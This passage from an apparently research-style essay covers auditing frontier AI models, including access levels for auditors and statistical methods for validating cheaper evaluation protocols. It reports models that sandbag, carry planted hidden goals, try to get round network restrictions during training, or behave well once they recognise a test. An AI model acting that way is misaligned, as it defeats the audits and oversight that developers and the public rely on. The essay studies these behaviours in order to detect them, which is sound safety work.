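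The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training. Auditors found the behaviour in only 22.2% of audits of these models on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditing method that works well on the easy targets can therefore create false confidence. Real models could be harder still to audit, because nobody planted their flaws in one narrow round of training.

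These results don't show that auditors can do without the weights, because the benchmark did not offer fine-tuning or a search through the training data. Anthropic found that searching the training data was important in the hidden-goal game, and fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging that was hardest to detect in the games by Taylor and colleagues. A stronger auditor might also make better use of the internal signals. The results do suggest that a developer can give an auditor more access than the auditor can use, especially when time is short.

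Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an auditor that names it in one of ten guesses isn't penalised for the other nine. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity but not specificity, and the same auditor might make ten false accusations against a harmless model.

### Saying how much an audit can support

"Independently tested" can mean a week of chatting with a model or a month of work on its weights. Two proposals from January 2026 would require auditors to state which kind of testing they did.

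Charnock and colleagues define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning, checkpoints, versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, broad description of training data, statements about internal results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Large jumps in capability |
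| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the safety filters themselves | Also the make-up of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | Models whose release depends on the results |

Each level builds on the one before. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Even so, Charnock and colleagues expect an AL1 audit to give only basic assurance and find mostly obvious problems. Outside testers had a week with Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today, while as far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

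The second proposal, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grades an audit's conclusion on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

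Looking at the whole company matters because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer may have a public product that behaves safely and a riskier internal version with wider permissions. It may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the tested system no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to expire when those assumptions stop being true. A light audit with a clear expiry condition could be more useful than a deep one that people keep citing after the system has changed.

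Some audits already go beyond testing a model before release. METR lists an October 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Secrecy and cost

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An auditor who fine-tunes a model or probes its filters will produce a record of how to defeat its safeguards that would help an attacker. Auditors who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally.

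Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this. Auditors can use an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work on site with accounts that expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. These precautions are ordinary in other industries. But the developer's staff have to set them up and supervise them, and Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may not have enough people. The burden is heaviest just before a release, when the same people are busiest.

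Outsiders can review the developer's tests instead of running their own, which takes fewer resources. OpenAI used this approach for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It had fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible, which required infrastructure that few outside groups have. Reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. This seems a sensible use of limited outside time when the main question is whether an expensive experiment was done well, but it is a poor way to find problems the developer didn't test for.

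Confidentiality can also affect what the public learns, even when an audit goes well. OpenAI's published contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Readers still can't tell whether a finding is missing because nobody made it or because the company didn't approve it, although the terms don't reduce what auditors can detect.

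### Testing earlier or releasing later

If the final testing window is too short, auditors can do more of their work before it opens. After the o3 evaluation, METR told OpenAI that testing a fully trained model gives only limited assurance, and suggested testing during development. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in 2026, arguing publicly that release is no longer the important barrier because a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

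Training also produces far more evidence than any audit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training process. Another model summarised and scored them, and researchers read the summaries and some of the transcripts. They found that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model had tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would let it take a shortcut. At that rate, an audit of 2,600 independent sessions would have a 27% chance of finding no attempts, while 200,000 training episodes would contain about 100.

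These transcripts already exist, so reading them requires no new runs of the model. Giving an auditor a sample could therefore be one of the cheapest ways to strengthen a short audit. The obstacle is secrecy, since the transcripts would show how the developer trains its models.

Early tests can't replace the final one, because the model keeps changing. According to The Decoder, a former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. That answer is less convincing for checkpoints from the middle of training, but auditors could still use these to get their tools working. Anthropic concluded after its 24-hour check that it should rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical problems wouldn't use up testing time.

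The other remedy is to release the model later. Opus 5 came out less than four weeks after Sonnet 5, so an audit of twenty business days, or four weeks, would have delayed Opus 5 even if the audit had started the day Sonnet 5 came out. An earlier start could avoid the delay, but only if the model was nearly finished by then. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a long audit that the results no longer apply to the released version.

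A delay also doesn't help if the auditors have no spare staff or still share one capped connection. If they can use the time, the developer could delay only some uses of the model. It could release the model for ordinary chat while auditors finish testing it as an agent, or keep it away from sensitive internal systems for longer than 24 hours. The developer loses some use of the model, but the auditors get time for the long sessions that Anthropic's check couldn't cover.

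## How to validate a cheaper protocol

Auditors who have only a week and developers who release often will keep using light protocols. Before relying on one, they can find out what it misses by running it and the full protocol on the same models and comparing the results. This takes more work than either protocol alone, but evaluators can then use the light protocol until something important changes.

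### Five steps

1. Fix the decision the test will serve. A light protocol that is good enough for choosing which models go to expert red-teamers may be too weak for clearing a model for release, because no later test would catch its misses.
2. Choose the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity before seeing any results. Otherwise, people under pressure to release a model can decide afterwards that whatever loss they found was acceptable.
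3. Run both protocols on the same models, including some that are known to be dangerous and some that are known to be harmless. The people running one protocol should not know the other's results.
4. Compare the verdicts, especially for models near the threshold.
5. Report every disagreement and, where possible, its cause.

To test a smaller computing budget, evaluators need only one set of long runs for the third step, because they can read the results at lower limits from those runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems, uses this method and does not tell the agents their cost or token budget. Evaluators can also test a cheaper grader on existing transcripts, but they need new runs to test most other shortcuts, such as simulated scenarios or a simpler scaffold.

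The fourth step matters because agreement on easy cases can hide a protocol's errors on hard ones. Suppose that 40 of 50 models are far from the threshold. The two protocols agree on all 40 but on only six of the ten models near the threshold. Overall agreement is 92%, but it is only 60% for the models near the threshold, where the choice of protocol could change the decision.

Disagreements between the light and full protocols are worth reporting one by one because they need different fixes. If the light protocol missed three models because its scaffold had no web browser, the evaluators can add one. If it missed a model that was sandbagging, more runs of the same test won't help. A model that only the light protocol flagged also deserves a closer look, since the full protocol may have been wrong.

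### High correlations and missed models

Many papers on cheaper testing report how closely scores from the light protocol correlate with scores from the full one. Suppose that both protocols flag a model as dangerous if it scores 50 or more. Four models score 35, 45, 52 and 58 on the full protocol, and each scores 10 points lower on the light one. The correlation is perfect, but the light protocol flags neither of the two dangerous models.

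In this case, lowering the light protocol's threshold to 40 would solve the problem, but only if the gap between the protocols stays the same for new models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that it often doesn't. The study used smaller sets of tasks to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks. The predicted rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the real ones in every type of test, but the accuracy of the predicted scores, measured by R², varied much more. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. It was 0.90 when the study left out one agent at a time, but 0.65 when it left out every agent with a particular scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² was negative, although the ranking correlation was still above 0.90.

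Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it drops the hardest tasks, which matter most in a risk assessment. Ndzomga recommends still running all the tasks to set up the method, check for drift and test models after major jumps in capability.

### Setting a margin

Evaluators can borrow the second step from medicine, where researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a cheaper or easier treatment is no more than slightly worse than the standard one. They choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and approve the new treatment only if the data rule out a larger loss.

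For two protocols tested on the same *n* dangerous models, let *b* be the number that only the full protocol caught and *c* the number that only the light one caught. The estimated loss of sensitivity is

loss = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

and, when there are enough disagreements, an approximate 95% upper limit on it is

loss + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose *n* is 100, *b* is 6 and *c* is 2. The estimated loss is 4 percentage points, and the upper limit is about 8.6. The light protocol passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5.

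An ordinary significance test is a poor way to validate a light protocol because it can fail to detect a large loss. If, out of 20 dangerous models, the light protocol misses 3 that the full one catches and catches none that the full one misses, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.25), mostly because the sample is small. But the estimated loss is 15 percentage points, and the true loss could be nearly twice that.

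The margin should depend on how much harm a miss would cause. A margin of 5 points allows one extra miss for every 20 dangerous models, which may be acceptable if a second test follows but unacceptable if the model is released next. Evaluators should also compare every new light protocol with the full one. If each version may lose 5 points compared with the one before, four successive versions could lose 20 points in total without any of them failing.

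### How many dangerous models a validation needs

Few models have clearly crossed the most serious thresholds, so evaluators rarely have 100 dangerous ones to test. With small numbers, even a perfect result leaves a lot of doubt. A protocol with sensitivity *s* catches all of *n* independent dangerous models with probability *s*^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that is still plausible:

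*s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The table gives this limit, along with the limit when the protocol misses one model.

| Dangerous models tested | Limit if it catches all | Limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 93 | 97% | 95% |

Catching 30 out of 30 models shows only that a protocol's sensitivity exceeds about 90%. To show that it exceeds 95%, the protocol has to catch 59 out of 59. A protocol with a true sensitivity of 97% would do that only 17% of the time, so evaluators who want a fair chance of approving it need far more than 59 models.

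Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The AuditBench collection has 56 models with planted flaws but only 14 different behaviours. If an auditor always found either all versions of a behaviour or none, finding the flaw in all 56 models would show only that its sensitivity is above 81%.

Evaluators can find more positives by validating a shortcut at a lower threshold that dozens of models have crossed, such as solving a certain set of hacking puzzles. This can show whether the shortcut loses a lot of sensitivity in general. It gives weaker evidence about the highest threshold, where tasks are longer and a small budget or poor scaffold may reduce sensitivity more.

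### Planted flaws as known positives

The other source of positives is model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden ability or flaw. Evaluators know the right answer for these models without relying on the full protocol, so they can also find out what both protocols miss.

The result of a validation can depend on the choice of model organism. A light protocol that relied on prompting would have passed a validation on the multiple-choice questions in *The Elicitation Game* but failed one that included the programming problems, where only training brought out the hidden ability of the most resistant models.

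It is unclear how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short, narrow round of training, which may leave traces a detector can learn to recognise. A flaw that arises over months of ordinary training may be more closely tied to the model's general habits and appear only in unusual situations. These differences would make planted flaws easier to detect than natural ones. But researchers also train some model organisms (models with planted flaws) to resist detection, which could make their flaws harder to detect than a natural flaw in a model that does not conceal its flaws.

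Results often fail to carry over even from one kind of planted flaw to another. In the AISI work on sandbagging, for example, adding noise to a model's weights was far better at exposing models that had been told to underperform than models trained to do so. There is no good reason to expect results to carry over more reliably to natural flaws. Evaluators should therefore treat a light protocol's failure on model organisms as strong evidence against it, and success as much weaker evidence for it.

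A successful validation is more convincing if evaluators hold back some types of planted flaw until the protocol is finished, so that nobody can design it around them. It also helps to include real failures. For example, evaluators could use AISI's replay of the attack by Claude Mythos 5 to check any cheaper test of that model. There are few such cases, though, and the famous ones may appear in later models' training data.

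A validation also needs harmless models, preferably some that look suspicious. Without them, a protocol that flags everything would achieve perfect sensitivity.

### Predicting full results from cheap ones

Instead of using a light protocol's score directly, evaluators can use it to predict the full score. Four groups tested this on models or agents they had left out when fitting their predictions:

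- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, stop an agent's run once its outcome looks predictable. They train one classifier to recognise coming success and another to recognise coming failure, using earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark.
- Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, replace long agent tasks with 100 short questions from ordinary benchmarks.
- Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use a model's scores on a few benchmarks to predict its scores on others.
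- *cua-speedrun* (2026) predicts a full score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, from 32 of its tasks.

| Method | Models or agents predicted | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 16 to 37 agents per benchmark | 1 to 2 (average) |
| Song and colleagues | 14 models | 3.8 (average) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 27 newly released models | 4.8 (median) |
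| *cua-speedrun* | 9 agents | 4.4 to 8.1 (average, by selection method) |

These errors are small enough for many everyday uses, such as choosing which version of a model to develop further. The savings vary a lot. Song and colleagues' questions cost less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation, while stopping runs early saves only 13% to 26% of the steps.

Averages are less useful near a threshold, since a median error of 4.8 points means that half of the errors are larger. A small average error can also be weak evidence that a method predicts well. Song and colleagues had their smallest average error, 2.1 points, on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, but they also predicted the ranking of models worst there, with a correlation of 0.67. This is probably because the models' scores were close together, so even a crude guess would have had a small error.

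Questions can also predict a benchmark score without testing the same skill. SWE-Bench Verified is a text-only test of fixing software, but 65 of the 100 questions that Song and colleagues' method chose to predict its scores involve images. These questions happened to separate the strongest of the 14 models. If a developer trained a new model to be unusually good at visual puzzles, its predicted programming score could rise even if its programming ability stayed the same. A dangerous skill could also improve without changing the score predicted for it.

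Elaborate methods of choosing tasks aren't always more accurate than picking them at random. For *cua-speedrun*, a method inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, compared with 6.0 for random selection and 4.4 for the best method.

Leaving out one model at a time is also an easier test than predicting the next release. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.5, the method could still learn from its successor, Opus 4.6. They warn that errors may grow for models with a new architecture or type of training. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) cites a systematic study that found predictions did get worse for models very different from those seen before. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the more realistic test, using only data from before each new model's release. Their median error was 4.8 points, barely higher than the 4.6 for randomly hidden scores, which is encouraging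 for ordinary benchmarks.

Stopping runs early can cause a capability evaluation to miss a success. On SWE-Bench Verified, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to stop about 35% of runs, and it predicted 95% of outcomes correctly. At that accuracy, about 9 of the 175 runs stopped in a 500-task test would be misclassified. Errors in both directions partly cancel in the average score, but a single success recorded as a failure could be the most important result in a risk assessment. Failing agents typically keep retrying the same edit and getting the same error. Newer models are better at recovering from such mistakes, so a classifier trained on older models might stop them too soon. Evaluators can avoid this on the most dangerous tasks by never stopping a run because it is predicted to fail.

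### Extending the budget curve

Evaluators can also run a model on a small token budget and extrapolate its success rate to a larger budget. If each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, as AISI found on its hacking tasks, a model that succeeded on 20% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 25% with 10 million would reach about 37% with 50 million.

Such forecasts work better for averages than for single tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran several models for 12 hours at a time on 134 tasks. One three-parameter formula fit the average curves for every family of tasks, but the curves for individual tasks varied widely. A risk assessment may depend on a single task, such as taking over a particular network.

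*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tried to forecast the results of single runs by AI research agents from the first 5% to 20% of each run's budget. Two language models and a specialised forecasting method did no better than the simplest guess, that the agent's best score so far would not change. The agents improved in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the language models predicted gains that never came. Reading several runs of the same task together did help the language models judge which tasks had the most room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. Partial runs can therefore help evaluators decide which tasks should get a larger budget, even when they can't predict the result of a single run.

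In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues similarly found that 20 runs of at most a million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, capped at 50 million tokens per run, so it could use more than 1,000 times as many tokens. But they found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would solve.

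Predictions are therefore best used to decide which models get a full test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a 90% interval for each prediction. If the threshold is 60 and the interval runs from 43 to 61, the evaluator should run the full protocol. An interval well below the threshold is a good reason to skip the full protocol only if the new model resembles those used to fit the method. Evaluators can also check whether the score is still rising at the budget cap. METR considers a score at one fixed budget sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off early as the budget grows.

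### Comparing protocols at equal cost

A full audit usually works better than one light audit, but evaluators should compare it with as many light audits as the same money would buy. For example, if a full audit catches 80% of misaligned models, a light one catches 30%, and the full audit costs ten times as much, evaluators should compare the 80% with the share that ten light audits catch together.

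In the first case, the misaligned models sometimes invent results during ordinary office work. Each light audit has a 30% chance of detecting this, whichever model it tests and whatever the earlier audits found. The chance that at least one of ten light audits detects it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, so the light audits are clearly the better choice.

In the second case, half of the misaligned models misbehave only in very long sessions, which the light audit can't simulate, so it never catches them. It has a 60% chance of catching each of the others, which means a single light audit still catches 30% of the misaligned models on average. Ten light audits catch nearly all of the models that misbehave in short sessions and none of the others, which is about 50% of the total, so the full audit is now much better.

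| Light audits per model | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Evaluators can't distinguish independent misses from a blind spot by running each light audit once, but they can by running it twice on each of a set of model organisms. If the misses are independent, about 9% of the models would be caught both times. If there is a blind spot, 18% would be, because the successes tend to fall on the same models.

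A fair comparison also has to include the cost of following up false alarms. Ten independent audits that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless models will flag 18% of them at least once.

The same choice comes up within a single task, where evaluators can run one long session or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but each tenfold increase eventually brought smaller gains. Independent sessions gain a constant amount for each tenfold increase in their total budget. Once a long session gains less than that, it is better to use the next tokens on a new session. The paper uses this point to set the number and length of sessions.

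The best way to split a budget between long and short runs may change with newer models. On all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, newer models tended to gain less from the short runs. Evaluators who rely on an equal-cost comparison from last year could therefore choose the wrong protocol for current models.

### Shorter tests in psychology and medicine

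Psychologists have been shortening questionnaires for decades. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, criticised researchers for assuming that the evidence for a full questionnaire also applied to its short form. They also objected to the common practice of comparing the two by calculating both scores from one set of answers to the full version. Random error in those answers affects both scores, so they look more alike than they would if people completed each version separately.

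This effect can be large. If a questionnaire has 40 unrelated items, a short form with 10 of them will still correlate at √(10/40), or 0.5, with the full score. The same happens when evaluators calculate a light protocol's score from a quarter of the full protocol's runs. Reusing runs is still a good way to estimate the average effect of a smaller budget, but evaluators should also run the light protocol separately on some of the models.

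Psychologists can also estimate how much precision a shorter test loses. A test's reliability is roughly the correlation between two equivalent versions of it. If the items that remain are similar to those removed, shortening a test to a fraction *m* of its length changes its reliability from *r* to

*mr* / [1 − (1 − *m*)*r*]

Cutting a test with a reliability of 0.90 to a quarter of its length would lower its reliability to about 0.69. For AI evaluations this estimate is probably too high, because evaluators often cut the longest and most unusual tasks.

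A closer comparison comes from medicine, where a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, often takes more than a year. Researchers therefore also produce rapid reviews, which search fewer sources or use fewer people. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* describes a comparison of 21 rapid reviews by the Scottish Medicines Consortium with reviews by NICE, its English counterpart. The main conclusions were similar in 20 of the 21 cases, although the methods differed markedly. This is a good result, but with so few cases the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 21%.

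Later studies looked more closely at how shortcuts affect a review's findings. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated the results of 2,512 completed reviews under several shortcuts, such as searching only one database or using only the largest trial. It used preset thresholds for small, moderate and large changes in the estimated effect. *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned non-inferiority study that would also consider how shorter searches affect a review's conclusions.

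A shortcut can leave the conclusion unchanged but make it less certain. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* asked people who had written full reviews whether the studies missed by a rapid version would matter. For one cancer topic, they would have kept their conclusion but been less certain of it. A shortened AI risk assessment should likewise report how much uncertainty the shortcuts add, even when the conclusion is the same.

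The medical evidence is limited. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* found few direct comparisons, and those had weak designs. Validation is also much easier in medicine than in AI testing, because researchers can shorten thousands of completed reviews. A less thorough search doesn't change the studies themselves, but an AI model may behave differently in a cheaper test because it detects that it is being tested.

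### When a validation expires

A validation applies only to the models, graders and conditions it covered. New models may gain more from a larger budget than old ones did, which would widen the gap between the protocols. According to AISI, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. So a set of tasks that represented the full test well for one generation may represent it poorly for the next.

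Changing the grader can also invalidate the result, even if only by updating the grading model. So can a new type of answer that the existing grader handles badly.

Evaluation awareness may be the hardest change to notice. Suppose the light protocol uses a simulated computer and the full one a real computer. If new models learn to recognise the simulation and behave well in it, the light protocol will miss behaviour that the full one still detects, and running both will reveal the problem. If the models recognise both tests, the two protocols may agree perfectly while missing the same behaviour. Evaluators can then find the problem only through other evidence, such as natural failures or records of the model's real work.

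### Keeping it up to date

The simplest way to check that a cheaper protocol remains valid is to run the full protocol on a random sample of the models it clears. Random selection prevents a developer from choosing convenient cases, as long as nobody draws the sample until the cheaper protocol's results are final.

Running the full protocol on only a small sample of cleared models can take a long time to reveal a dangerous one that the light protocol missed. Suppose a developer clears 40 models in a year, two of them are dangerous, and the full protocol would catch each of these 90% of the time. Full tests on a random ten of the 40 would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Comparing the two protocols' scores gives an earlier warning. If the light protocol scored an average of 6 points below the full one during validation and now scores 12 points below it on ten models, something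 has probably changed, even if every verdict is still the same.

Evaluators can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. They might fully test half of the cleared models near the threshold and a tenth of the other cleared models. To estimate the total number of misses, they would count each miss near the threshold twice and every other miss ten times. Shen and colleagues developed a method for combining a few human labels with many machine labels. It also suits this problem, with full verdicts replacing the human labels and light verdicts replacing the machine labels.

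Some changes should trigger a new validation straight away:

- a new model family, training method or scaffold
- a new or updated grader
- a clear rise in how often models recognise the light test
- scores so high or so low that the light test no longer separates models
- an incident or a full test that reveals something the light protocol missed

Evaluators should write these triggers down in advance, with numbers where possible, and add a fixed expiry date in case none of them occurs. A developer about to release a model could otherwise easily argue that the latest change was too small to matter.

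Until the new validation is finished, evaluators can widen the safety margin. For example, if the full protocol's threshold is 50 and the light protocol scored at most 12 points too low for 95% of the models in the last validation, the light protocol should flag models that score 38 or higher. If two generations of models have come out since that validation and the gap tends to grow by 2 points per generation, the cut-off should fall to 34. More harmless models will then need a full test, so the light protocol becomes more expensive to use as its validation gets older.
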